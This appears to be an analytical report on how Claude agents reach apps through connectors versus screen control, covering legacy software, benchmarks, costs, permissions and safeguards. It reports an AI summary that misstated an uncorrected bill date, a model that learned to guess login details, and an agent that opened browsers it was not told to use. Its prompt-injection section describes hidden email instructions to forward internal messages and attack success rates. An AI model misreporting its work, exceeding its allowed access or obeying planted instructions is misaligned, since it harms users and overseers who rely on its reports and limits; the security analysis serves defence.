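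Under a tool order, Claude would have to finish one action, read the result and then choose the next tool. A program can do all of this without another call to the model. It can also stop before a harmful click, whereas an ordinary batch of screen actions continues after a click in the wrong place.

On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.1% with the full OpenGCUA set-up, compared with 65.7% when it could send batches of clicks and commands. It needed about 61 steps either way. The full set-up also let the model keep a list of unfinished work and decide when to take screenshots, so writing programs may not account for all of the 4.4-point gain. The test used clicks and a shell but no connectors.

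A program can only check what it can read. If a button's colour in a screenshot is the only evidence that it is active, the program usually has to stop so the model can look at the screenshot. Long programs are also harder for a user to follow, so OpenGCUA has the model state the purpose of each one before it runs.

Anthropic could combine all three approaches by keeping connectors as the default first choice, training Claude on the exceptions and letting it mix routes within a step. The results for Opus 5 suggest that a strong model benefits from that freedom, and they don't support making the order strict.

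### Other companies' orders

OpenAI's guidance follows a different order, according to Zhou and colleagues. Since GPT-6 Astra came out, the company's guide to computer use has favoured having the model control the computer with short pieces of code, rather than mainly with an older mouse-and-keyboard tool. The examples use PyAutoGUI, which lets code move the mouse and type, and Playwright, which lets it operate a browser.

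That advice is about how a model should issue its actions, while Anthropic's order is about how Claude should reach an app. A PyAutoGUI program still clicks on the screen, so it would come last in Anthropic's order even though it follows OpenAI's recommendation. The two companies agree only that individual mouse and keyboard actions should not be the first choice. Zhou and colleagues do not mention a preference for connectors in their account.

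On people's computers, OpenGCUA follows its own order, starting with the method that disturbs the user least. The agent first tries to operate a button or field through the accessibility system, which describes the contents of a window to software such as screen readers. If that doesn't work, it sends clicks to a particular window, in the background where possible. It takes over the pointer and keyboard only as a last resort, after coordinating with the user.

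## Software that has no API

Agents still need screen control because some software offers no better way in. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, a month before it brought screen control to the Mac. "Almost every organization has software it can't easily automate," Anthropic wrote, referring to specialised systems older than modern interfaces such as APIs. Customers previously had to build a custom connector for an AI to use such a system, but a model that uses a computer as a person does can work with the system as it is. VentureBeat gave insurance portals, government databases, hospital scheduling tools and ERP systems, which companies use to manage things like stock, orders and accounts, as examples.

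Neither Anthropic nor VentureBeat gives a count, so "almost every" is an impression, though a plausible one. *Agentic Nesting* (2026), a paper on linking business programs, notes that the usual methods need every program to have an API, which many older and third-party programs lack. But an agent can use some programs without an API by means other than the screen, and being able to open a program doesn't necessarily mean it can finish a day's work there.

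### What "no API" can mean

People use the phrase for at least four situations.

Some programs have no API. An appointment program that a clinic bought twenty years ago might be one. The clinic may still be able to get at the data, for example through a database that a connector could read or a file that the program can export. Writing to the database directly is riskier than reading it, because it bypasses the checks the program makes when someone fills in a form. If the clinic can't get the data out and the program's maker has gone out of business, the clinic has to rely on screen control.

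Other programs have an API but no connector. For example, some hospital record systems have APIs that follow FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. According to *A Data-Driven Framework for Identifying and Prioritizing RPA Opportunities in Healthcare Processes* (2026), staff can link these systems to other software with a visual tool such as n8n. Screen control is only a stopgap for such programs, because a developer can build the missing connector, or an agent with a terminal can call the API, as one did in the test by Bechard and colleagues.

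A vendor may also have an API that it doesn't let customers use. American hospitals need an insurer's approval before some treatments, and staff often request it by copying details from the patient's record into the insurer's website. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes healthcare systems as having gated access and limited documentation. Even if the insurer has an API, the hospital may get only the web pages, and it then has to use them unless the insurer opens the API. The insurer could also forbid automated use, so the hospital should check the terms first. Since these are websites, Claude would normally use its browser tools and not screen control.

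The last situation is a remote desktop. With software from companies such as Citrix, a program runs on a central server and the user's computer receives only a picture of its window. The program may have a good API that the IT department could use, but if Claude runs on the user's computer, it can see only the picture and has to use the screen. Running Claude on the server instead would give it access to more than the picture.

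### Scripts that click

Companies were automating such programs long before language models could operate them. Robotic process automation (RPA) follows a script that imitates a person's clicks and typing. UiPath, Automation Anywhere and Microsoft's Power Automate are three of the main products. *A Data-Driven Framework for Identifying and Prioritizing RPA Opportunities in Healthcare Processes* rates this kind of platform as the most capable with old hospital programs that have no API, including those that run through Citrix. The platforms also store passwords securely and keep audit logs.

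RPA's predecessor, screen scraping, replayed recorded mouse movements. If an update moved the "Save" button on an old order form, the script clicked on empty space or on whatever had replaced the button. According to *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025), RPA improved on this by working with the logical elements of a window instead of coordinates. A script that looks for a button named "Save" can still find it after it moves.

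The script may fail, however, if the update renames the button "Submit order" or adds a confirmation page, because it has no step for either change. A model can read the new label, work out that this is the button it needs and deal with the extra page. But it has to work this out every time, even if nothing has changed, and it may get it wrong.

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compares a script with an AI agent on a real task. A breast specialist in Brazil had been downloading patients' mammography and ultrasound reports by hand from a laboratory's old web portal. The portal had no link to the platform that holds the patients' records and no button for saving a report as a PDF. The researchers wrote a script and built an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small Google model. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

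| | Script | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct reports downloaded, out of 142 | 142 | 137 |
| Documents downloaded by mistake | 5 | 11 |
| Average time per patient | 16 s | 207 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The script was better on every measure. The agent was also less predictable. It missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the patients and the portal were the same. Schulz and colleagues also report that both methods got every expected report for every registered patient, which can't be true of the agent's first round. The script's mistakes came from a fault in how it chose which part of the page to save, and they stopped once the researchers corrected it.

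But the portal's layout didn't change during the trial, so the trial did not test whether the agent would have handled a moved button better. A stronger model might also have made fewer mistakes. On the other hand, the agent had help from ordinary code, which did the downloading and much of the filtering.

The two approaches also work well together. Schulz and colleagues describe earlier research in which a model wrote code to collect data from a website, and the code then ran without the model. Similarly, a Claude user could have Claude Code write a script for the portal, run it every day, and ask Claude to fix it when it breaks. The user would pay for the model's reasoning mainly when something changed. Someone would still have to check the results, since a script can save the wrong document without reporting an error.

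RPA companies are combining the approaches too. UiPath sells Screen Agent, which can run on models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. In *Technical Tuesday*, UiPath says it "adapts to unexpected changes as it runs". But in its analysis of errors from its own 2025 tests on a benchmark called UI-CUBE, UiPath wrote that agents often got stuck when an interface behaved unexpectedly, and that they had no reliable way to explore without risking an irreversible action.

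### Long business tasks

Cristescu, Park and colleagues at UiPath published *UI-CUBE* in November 2025. It has 136 simple tasks, such as picking a date, and 90 complex ones, such as copying customer details from a spreadsheet into a form. Forty of the complex tasks use imitations of business software, including Salesforce, SAP and Workday. *UI-CUBE* tested five agents that worked from screenshots and compared them with people who had never used the programs.

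| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97.9% | 61.2% |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 84.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 9.5% |

These were the highest- and lowest-scoring agents. As a group, the agents achieved 68–87% of human performance on simple tasks but only 15–32% on complex ones. Claude's success rate on simple tasks also fell from 89.0% at a resolution of 1024×768 to 37.5% on a 4K screen.

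UiPath sells automation, and its own agent ranked first, so it has an interest in these results. The step limit may also have made some of the complex tasks impossible. According to UiPath's web page on the benchmark, which gives slightly different scores, each agent could take at most 50 steps, while people averaged 75 on the business-process tasks and 73 on the copying tasks.

Cristescu and colleagues draw two conclusions that their results don't establish. They treat the human score of 61.2% as a realistic ceiling for current AI, but people lost some points because they had to type answers by hand in a strict data format, a task that is easy for a model. They also argue that the agents' weakness on complex tasks reflects basic limits in their design that better training won't fix, but the HealthAdminBench results from five months later suggest otherwise.

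HealthAdminBench is closer to the work Anthropic had in mind. Bedi and colleagues spent more than 100 hours watching hospital staff do administrative work, then built imitations of a patient record system, two insurers' portals and a fax service. They wrote 135 tasks, such as requesting an insurer's approval or appealing a refused claim. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, completed 36.3% of them. Training an open model on 100 tasks raised its success rate on other tasks by 23 percentage points, enough to beat Claude.

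The agents did much better on parts of tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 82.8% of the individual checks, but a task counted as complete only if the agent passed every one. That standard is reasonable for this work because an insurer may reject a request over one missing document. Real portals would be harder in one respect, since Bedi and colleagues left out CAPTCHAs, two-step logins and sessions that time out.

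*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, May 2026) has even longer tasks, which take over 100 steps on average. It uses 23 real open-source web programs for work such as accounting, project management and healthcare administration, and almost all of its 106 tasks involve at least two programs. The agents worked in a browser and could not use APIs. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did best but completed only four tasks (3.8%). Opus 4.7 scored 43.9% when partial progress counted.

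Shi and colleagues explain the gap with a simple formula. If an agent has a probability *p* of passing each check, and the checks are independent, its chance of passing all *N* is

*p*<sup>*N*</sup>.

An agent that passes each check 95% of the time would therefore complete only about 54% of tasks with 12 checks. At 43.9% per check, the formula gives about a 0.03% chance of passing ten checks, but Opus 4.7 completed 3.8% of tasks. Its failures probably cluster, because some tasks are harder than others and one early mistake can spoil several later steps.

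Shi and colleagues give an example of such a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 had to add a company as a customer in an accounting program. It also filled in the contact person's name, so the program saved the customer as an individual. Claude then attached invoices and a payment to the wrong kind of customer. It lost 10 of the task's 33 points because of this one error. A later report showed the person's name with the company's name in brackets and the expected balance, and Claude took this as confirmation that everything was right.

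In another task, Claude noticed that it had dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March and planned to correct it, but moved on to the payment without doing so. Its final summary gave the correct date, so someone who relied on the summary would have had no reason to check the bill.

Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the tests. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five web, business and desktop tests, possibly including some of those discussed above, had marked as failures. In 10.7% of the runs, the scoring program had rejected a valid result, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. If SaaS-Bench wrongly rejected valid results at the same rate, Opus 4.7's true success rate would be about 14%, much higher than its score, but it would still fail most tasks.

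### Newer models

The published results for both benchmarks are old. UiPath's page lists only 2025 models, and the SaaS-Bench results stop at Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Other tests suggest that newer models are much better at long tasks. The clearest sign is GPT-6 Astra's score of 76.9% on OSWorld 2.0, which has workflows of several hundred steps (*OSWorld 2.0*, 2026). That score isn't directly comparable with the 3.8%, because the tasks and scoring are different.

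MyPCBench has 184 tasks on a simulated PC with 17 web apps, office software and a user's files. The tasks are much shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0. The model in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) got 58.7% of them completely right using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Claude Opus 4.8 got 80% of the information-gathering tasks completely right, but none of those labelled "counterfactual".

Following business rules remains difficult. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results from a test of 657 office workflows across 40 simulated apps. Claude Fable 5 led but achieved only 48.6% of the objectives without breaking a rule. The test covered business work in general, not screen control, so it suggests that better screen control would solve only part of the problem.

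None of these tests uses real legacy software. They mostly use modern web apps or imitations of them, and several of the imitated products have APIs. An obscure old program could be harder for a model to operate, because training data contains less about it. UiPath found that agents often couldn't tell what an unlabelled icon did, and expected this to be worse in less popular programs.

Letting the agent explore a program beforehand may help. *OSExpert* (2026) reports that existing agents completed at most about 10% of long tasks, while an agent that had first explored the software completed about 30%. A company could do this once for each program and reuse what the agent learned. It should use a test copy of the program, because an agent that clicks an unknown icon to see what it does might delete something.

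### Evidence from real workplaces

Most of the evidence that Claude can handle legacy software at work is customer testimony that accompanied the launch of Sonnet 4.6. Will Harvey, a co-founder of Convey, called the model "a clear improvement over anything else we've tested". Jamie Cuffe, chief executive of Pace, told VentureBeat that it scored 94% on the company's own benchmark of complex insurance tasks. VentureBeat doesn't say what those tasks were or how people would have scored on them. The 94% could still be accurate, because a company that automates one kind of work can tune its instructions for it, whereas an agent in SaaS-Bench starts with only the task, the addresses of the programs and the login details.

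The Brazilian trial is better documented and used a real portal, but it was short and involved a different model. Older scripted automation has a longer record. For example, *InfraMind* (2025) mentions an RPA system that operated building equipment remotely and cut energy use in trials at a large shopping mall.

A company might avoid screen control even when its agent is capable of it. *From Benchmarks to Business Impact*, by Shlomov, Oved and colleagues, describes a pilot in IBM's recruitment business. The agent could work through APIs or a browser, but IBM disabled browser use for governance reasons and gave it 13 read-only APIs. It was nearly as accurate as specialised agents, although IBM had not yet put it into full production. IBM could rely on APIs because they existed, but a clinic with an old desktop program may not have that option.

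### Reading a window without looking at it

Accessibility data, which OpenGCUA tries first, is an option between an API and a screenshot. On a Mac, an app can report that an element is a button named "Send", that it is active and that software can press it. An agent with this data can press the button without working out its coordinates and, like an RPA script, can find the button after it has moved.

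*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes an MCP server that gives agents this data. The server uses accessibility data where it can, then text recognised in the screenshot, and finally the image itself. On Mac tasks, it raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 41.1% to 50.0%. The rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3% in apps with good accessibility data, and from 27.8% to 33.3% in apps with poor data.

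Claude Code's success rate rose from 33.3% to 43.8% on a smaller set of 96 tasks, but this figure is less reliable. Liu and colleagues counted the best result from three settings, one without Tactile and two with it, so Claude Code couldn't score lower than it did without Tactile. The extra attempts alone would probably have raised its score. They call the result an upper bound.

Tactile is a good option for an old desktop program that has no API but was built from standard buttons and text fields. It is less useful if the program's makers drew their own controls, because these may have no names. With a remote desktop, Tactile has to fall back on the image of the screen, as Claude does. Tactile also has to choose which elements to show, because a full list can overwhelm a model. When an agent scheduled a meeting in Zoom, the window with its date picker open contained 468 elements.

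### When a custom connector pays for itself

For a task that someone repeats often enough, building a custom connector can be cheaper than using screen control, although Anthropic presents screen control as a way to avoid building one. The connector doesn't need an API, because a developer can put an RPA script inside an MCP server. Claude then calls an operation such as "download report" and the script does the clicking. Under Anthropic's tool order, Claude would try this connector first and could use the screen if an update broke the script.

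The number of reports a year at which the two routes cost the same is

yearly cost of the connector / (screen cost per report − connector cost per report).

In the Brazilian trial, computing cost $0.187 per report for the agent and $0.030 for the script. The rest of this example assumes that a clerk who costs $30 an hour spends a minute checking each report from the agent and 12 seconds checking each one from the connector. Checking adds $0.50 and $0.10, which brings the totals to $0.687 and $0.130, so the connector saves about $0.56 per report.

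| Assumed cost of the connector in its first year | Reports needed to break even |
| --- | --- |
| $1,700 ($500 to build, $1,200 for upkeep) | about 3,050 |
| $7,200 ($6,000 to build, $1,200 for upkeep) | about 12,900 |
| $31,200 ($30,000 to build, $1,200 for upkeep) | about 56,000 |

Under the middle estimate, the clinic would need about 52 reports every working day. At the agent's speed in the trial, that would occupy one desktop for about three hours a day. For the 71 reports the researchers actually needed, the connector would have saved only about $40, so screen control would have been the sensible choice.

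The result depends heavily on the clerk's time. If nobody checked the reports, the connector would save only about $0.16 per report, and the middle estimate would rise to about 45,900 reports. But the calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes, which could far exceed the cost of checking if a doctor relied on the wrong report.

The cost of building a connector varies just as much. Shlomov and colleagues say a specialised agent usually takes three to nine months to develop. The highest estimate in the table covers three months of a developer's time at an assumed $10,000 a month, while the lowest assumes that Claude writes most of the code. Better models therefore make both routes cheaper, and it isn't obvious that screen control will benefit more.

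A company may want a connector even if it doesn't save money. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a service can check who is making an API call, reject invalid values and record the request. These checks and records are harder to implement when an agent makes the same request through a series of clicks. A script inside a connector has some of these advantages because its developer can limit what it accepts and log what it does.

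### The organisations that had to wait

Anthropic's argument was about organisations, but its Team and Enterprise customers got screen control in the desktop app eight months later than individual subscribers. A company with thousands of employees is much more likely than an individual with a Mac to depend on an old insurance system.

Before Anthropic offered screen control in Cowork, companies could use Claude for this work by building their own software on Anthropic's API or buying a product that used it. For example, the RPA company UiPath (2026) announced in January that a version of its Screen Agent powered by Claude Opus 4.5 had taken first place on OSWorld-Verified.

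The delay makes some sense, because a company that lets an agent into its accounting system needs to control who can use it and keep a record of what it does, and RPA platforms already allowed both. But because of the delay, Anthropic's first eight months of experience with the desktop feature came from individual subscribers, who probably used it on little of the software that Anthropic had described in February. Hospitals with HIPAA-configured accounts still don't have access.

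## Permissions and security on the two routes

Before Claude can answer Dana, the user has to give it access to Slack. A connector gives Claude access to that one service, within limits that Slack enforces, while screen control gives it access to an app on the user's own computer, where Claude can do almost anything the user can. The case for the tool order depends on the assumption that people can contain the risks of both routes.

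### What the user grants

If the user lets Claude search Slack through the connector but not post, Slack's server rejects any attempt to post, whether Claude makes it by mistake or because someone has tricked it. Claude can't bypass this check because it runs on the server.

Approving the Slack app for screen control gives Claude more access than the Slack connector does. Claude can then send, edit and delete messages, because the user can do so in the app. Anthropic doesn't describe a setting that would let Claude read Slack's window but not post from it. The macOS permissions for screen control aren't limited to particular apps, so Anthropic's software has to keep Claude to the approved ones.

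Some apps give access to far more than their own contents. When Claude asks to use Finder, Claude Code warns the user that this would let Claude read or write any file. It shows similar warnings for System Settings and for terminals and code editors, which Anthropic describes as "equivalent to shell access" even though Claude can only click in them. The user can still approve all of these apps.

Screen control also runs without a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can affect. Claude works directly on the user's desktop, whereas Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses they can reach.

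Anthropic gives developers more cautious advice. It suggests running computer use in a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the real one), keeping login details away from Claude, and allowing only listed websites. A developer can then delete the virtual machine after a mistake, which a Cowork user can't do with their Mac. This leaves Cowork users with less protection than Anthropic recommends for developers. The difference is hard to avoid, because a fresh virtual machine would have none of the apps, files and logins that make screen control useful to Cowork users.

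Without a sandbox, Claude can affect apps the user never approved. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an email app and the link opens in Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Opening the link may itself take an action, such as accepting an invitation. Claude can affect apps the user has blocked in the same way.

Browser permissions are narrower. In the built-in Browser pane of Claude Code's desktop version, the user approves each website separately, either once or permanently. Classifiers, programs that sort content or actions into categories such as safe and risky, also review Claude's clicks and typing on external sites. Anthropic says that if a classifier flags an action, the user gets a prompt even in a mode that normally skips prompts.

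### Anthropic's safeguards

Claude has to ask before it uses an app for the first time in a session. In Claude Code, the approval lasts until the session ends, or for 30 minutes if Dispatch started the session. The shorter limit makes sense because a Dispatch user is probably away from the computer. App approval keeps Claude out of unrelated apps, but it doesn't control what Claude does in an approved one.

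Cowork blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, while in Claude Code, according to its documentation, Claude can view trading platforms but not operate them. In the desktop app, users can add other apps to a blocklist, and Claude's requests to use those apps fail automatically. The command-line version doesn't have a blocklist yet.

When Claude Code takes over the screen, it hides the user's other apps, so a bank statement in another window stays out of the screenshots and away from stray clicks. Private material inside the approved app remains visible. For example, a Slack window open at Dana's message may also show the names of confidential channels. In its guidance for Cowork, Anthropic warns that Claude can see anything visible on the screen or in approved apps, and advises users to close sensitive files first.

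The command-line version also leaves its own terminal window out of screenshots. Otherwise, Claude could read prompts from its own session as if they were new information.

Pressing Esc anywhere on the computer stops Claude. Claude Code intercepts the key press before it reaches the app underneath, so an attacker can't use Esc to dismiss a warning. Pressing Esc only helps if the user notices a problem in time.

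Anthropic has also trained Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring money, deleting files and entering sensitive data. It acknowledges that "no safeguards are perfect", and says this training isn't absolute and shouldn't replace blocking sensitive apps.

Anthropic advises users not to approve banking, healthcare or government apps. It also advises against using screen control for legal documents, medical information or apps that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, that last category would include Slack and most email programs.

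Anthropic's advice also excludes much of the software that makes screen control useful, such as government databases and hospital scheduling tools. A clinic that follows it can't use the desktop feature for its old appointment program. It would need a custom connector, or a developer's setup on an isolated machine.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can try to control Claude by planting instructions in something it reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report it published with that model on 1 September, describes an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. If a user asks an agent to summarise their inbox, the agent may read those instructions and follow them as though the user had given them. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because they can send the same email to thousands of people.

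Through a connector, Claude receives an email as text in a labelled field. The label shows that the words came from a message, but Claude still has to recognise that they aren't the user's instructions. Through the screen, Claude sees the email as part of a picture that may also contain adverts, notifications or text inside images. Screen control therefore exposes Claude to more text unrelated to the task, although a connector's search results can also include messages from strangers.

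At launch, Anthropic said its system automatically scans activations for signs of prompt injection when Claude uses a computer. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text and images. Such a scanner looks for patterns associated with attacks, so in principle it can catch attacks with new wording.

Anthropic now runs "prompt injection probes" in many of its products. They check the results of Claude's actions, such as a web page or a message, before Claude acts on them. Auto mode, the default in Claude Code, adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. An attacker then has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

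### Measured injection rates

Anthropic's September system card has results for several routes. The table shows how often attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded.

| Test | Route | What the figure measures | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Tool use | Chance of success within 15 tries | 0.0% | – |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Coding | Chance of success within 15 tries | 0.3% | – |
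| Gray Swan benchmark | Screen | Chance of success within 15 tries | 4.1% | – |
| Adaptive attacker | Screen | Share of all attempts | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Adaptive attacker, stronger version | Coding | Share of all attempts | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Anthropic's browser test | Browser | Share of all attempts | 2.64% | 0% |

The first three rows give the fairest comparison between routes. Gray Swan, a security company, built the benchmark with model developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or making a payment. Gray Swan chose the attacks from public competitions because they worked against several models.

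"Tool use" is the closest category to connectors, so these results suggest connectors are safer than screen control. But the evidence is weak, because only five of 7,124 runs across all three routes ended in a successful attack. The scenarios also differ between routes, so the screen tasks may have been easier to attack.

Anthropic warns that testing with a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. So it also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns which attacks work. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario. It succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts in the screen-control tests. In the coding tests, a stronger version of Shade succeeded in more than half of its attempts and in 38 of 40 scenarios.

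Much of the coding figure reflects an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier suspects that it involves hacking, which happened to about 64% of requests in this test. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The coding result still matters to users because they get the same substitution. The attacker in this test is also unusually strong, since it can practise on the exact scenarios used.

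Anthropic reports no test of this adaptive kind for connectors. The 0.0% for tool use comes only from the fixed attacks.

The browser test is closest to the real product because it ran in Cowork. Professional testers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and each of the 110 scenarios allowed ten attempts. Of the 1,100 attempts, 29 succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode on. Cowork always runs the probes, so users are never without any safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts succeed with the probes on and auto mode off.

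The different units make some of the results look further apart than they are. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>15</sup>.

A result of 4.1% would then mean about 0.28% per try. That is still four times Shade's 0.07% for the screen, but the gap is much smaller than it first appears. The two tests also used different attacks and scenarios, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

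The same model can get different results on different versions of a test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 tries for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September card reports 4.8% for the same model, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to the benchmark. The Decoder also reported that Opus 5 resisted every browser attack in 129 scenarios, but in the September test it failed in seven of 110 scenarios without safeguards.

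The improvement since Anthropic launched screen control is probably real, though. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, released the month before the launch. Without safeguards, a single attack through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so they may come from the same 14 scenarios in which Shade later succeeded against Fable 5.1 only twice.

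The probes seem to have contributed less to this progress than the models did. For Claude Fable 5, they lowered the success rate of screen attacks from 2.50% to 1.93%. In coding, however, they cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 86.87% to 34.09%.

Anthropic has released newer models since September's tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in at least some cases. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

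Even a very low success rate can matter when an attack is easy to repeat. An email that reached 10,000 people's agents and worked 0.07% of the time would succeed against about seven of them. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### Is the more precise route safer?

Narrow permissions are the best reason to expect connectors to be safer, because no planted instruction can make Claude use a permission the user has withheld. But the connector's maker has to offer narrow permissions, and users have to choose them. None of Slack's search scopes, for example, limits Claude to last week's messages. As Zhu and Cai point out, MCP makes it easier to connect systems but doesn't establish that an agent should have the access it gets.

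The limits on a connector also help when there is no attacker. While training Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that some practice tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that the habit had spread to other computer-use tasks. It removed those tasks from later training runs. A model with that habit could try passwords in a login window on the screen, but a connector gives it no password box to type into. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it has been given.

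Connector calls are easier to log and check than clicks, but a log doesn't prevent harm. If a planted instruction makes Claude forward a contract, the call can still be valid, and the service will accept it. Preventing this requires comparing the action with the user's request before it runs. That should be easier for a connector call, which names a message and a recipient, than for a click, which gives a position on the screen.

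A connector to a mailbox might let Claude search years of email in a few calls, whereas the screen shows only a small part at a time. But Claude can search the same mailbox through the screen once the user approves the email app, so using the screen limits how fast an attacker could collect messages more than which ones they could reach.

A connector can also send a message before the user has time to object. The simplest fix is to have Claude prepare a draft, which Slack's connector supports, or ask before sending. Screen control can also be too fast to supervise. Claude can click, type and press Return in a single batch, so Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action. The user may also be looking at something else in background mode, or be away from the computer when using Dispatch.

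Both routes can bring in hostile text, so Claude still needs injection defences when it uses a connector. A read-only connector is still clearly safer than an approved app in which Claude can also post. The advantage is smaller for a connector that can read everything and send anything, especially if Claude uses it without asking, but even that connector doesn't expose the rest of the desktop.

Claude can also combine permissions from the two routes. Suppose a user gives Claude a read-only email connector and approves the Slack app for screen control. A planted instruction in an email could reach Claude through the connector and lead it to post private information in Slack. Trying connectors first doesn't prevent this, because both routes remain open. Users can reduce the risk by leaving screen control off until a task needs it, which is practical if connectors cover most of their work.

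In Claude Code, Claude can still reach the desktop through Bash when screen control is off. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking it to find the cause of an unwanted scrollbar and then leaving the computer. He returned to see it open a window in his regular Firefox browser and go to the faulty part of his app, though he hadn't told it to use browser automation. It later opened Safari too. It was working through Bash, which comes before the browser and the screen in Anthropic's order. Users can prevent this by choosing Manual mode, in which Claude asks before running commands.
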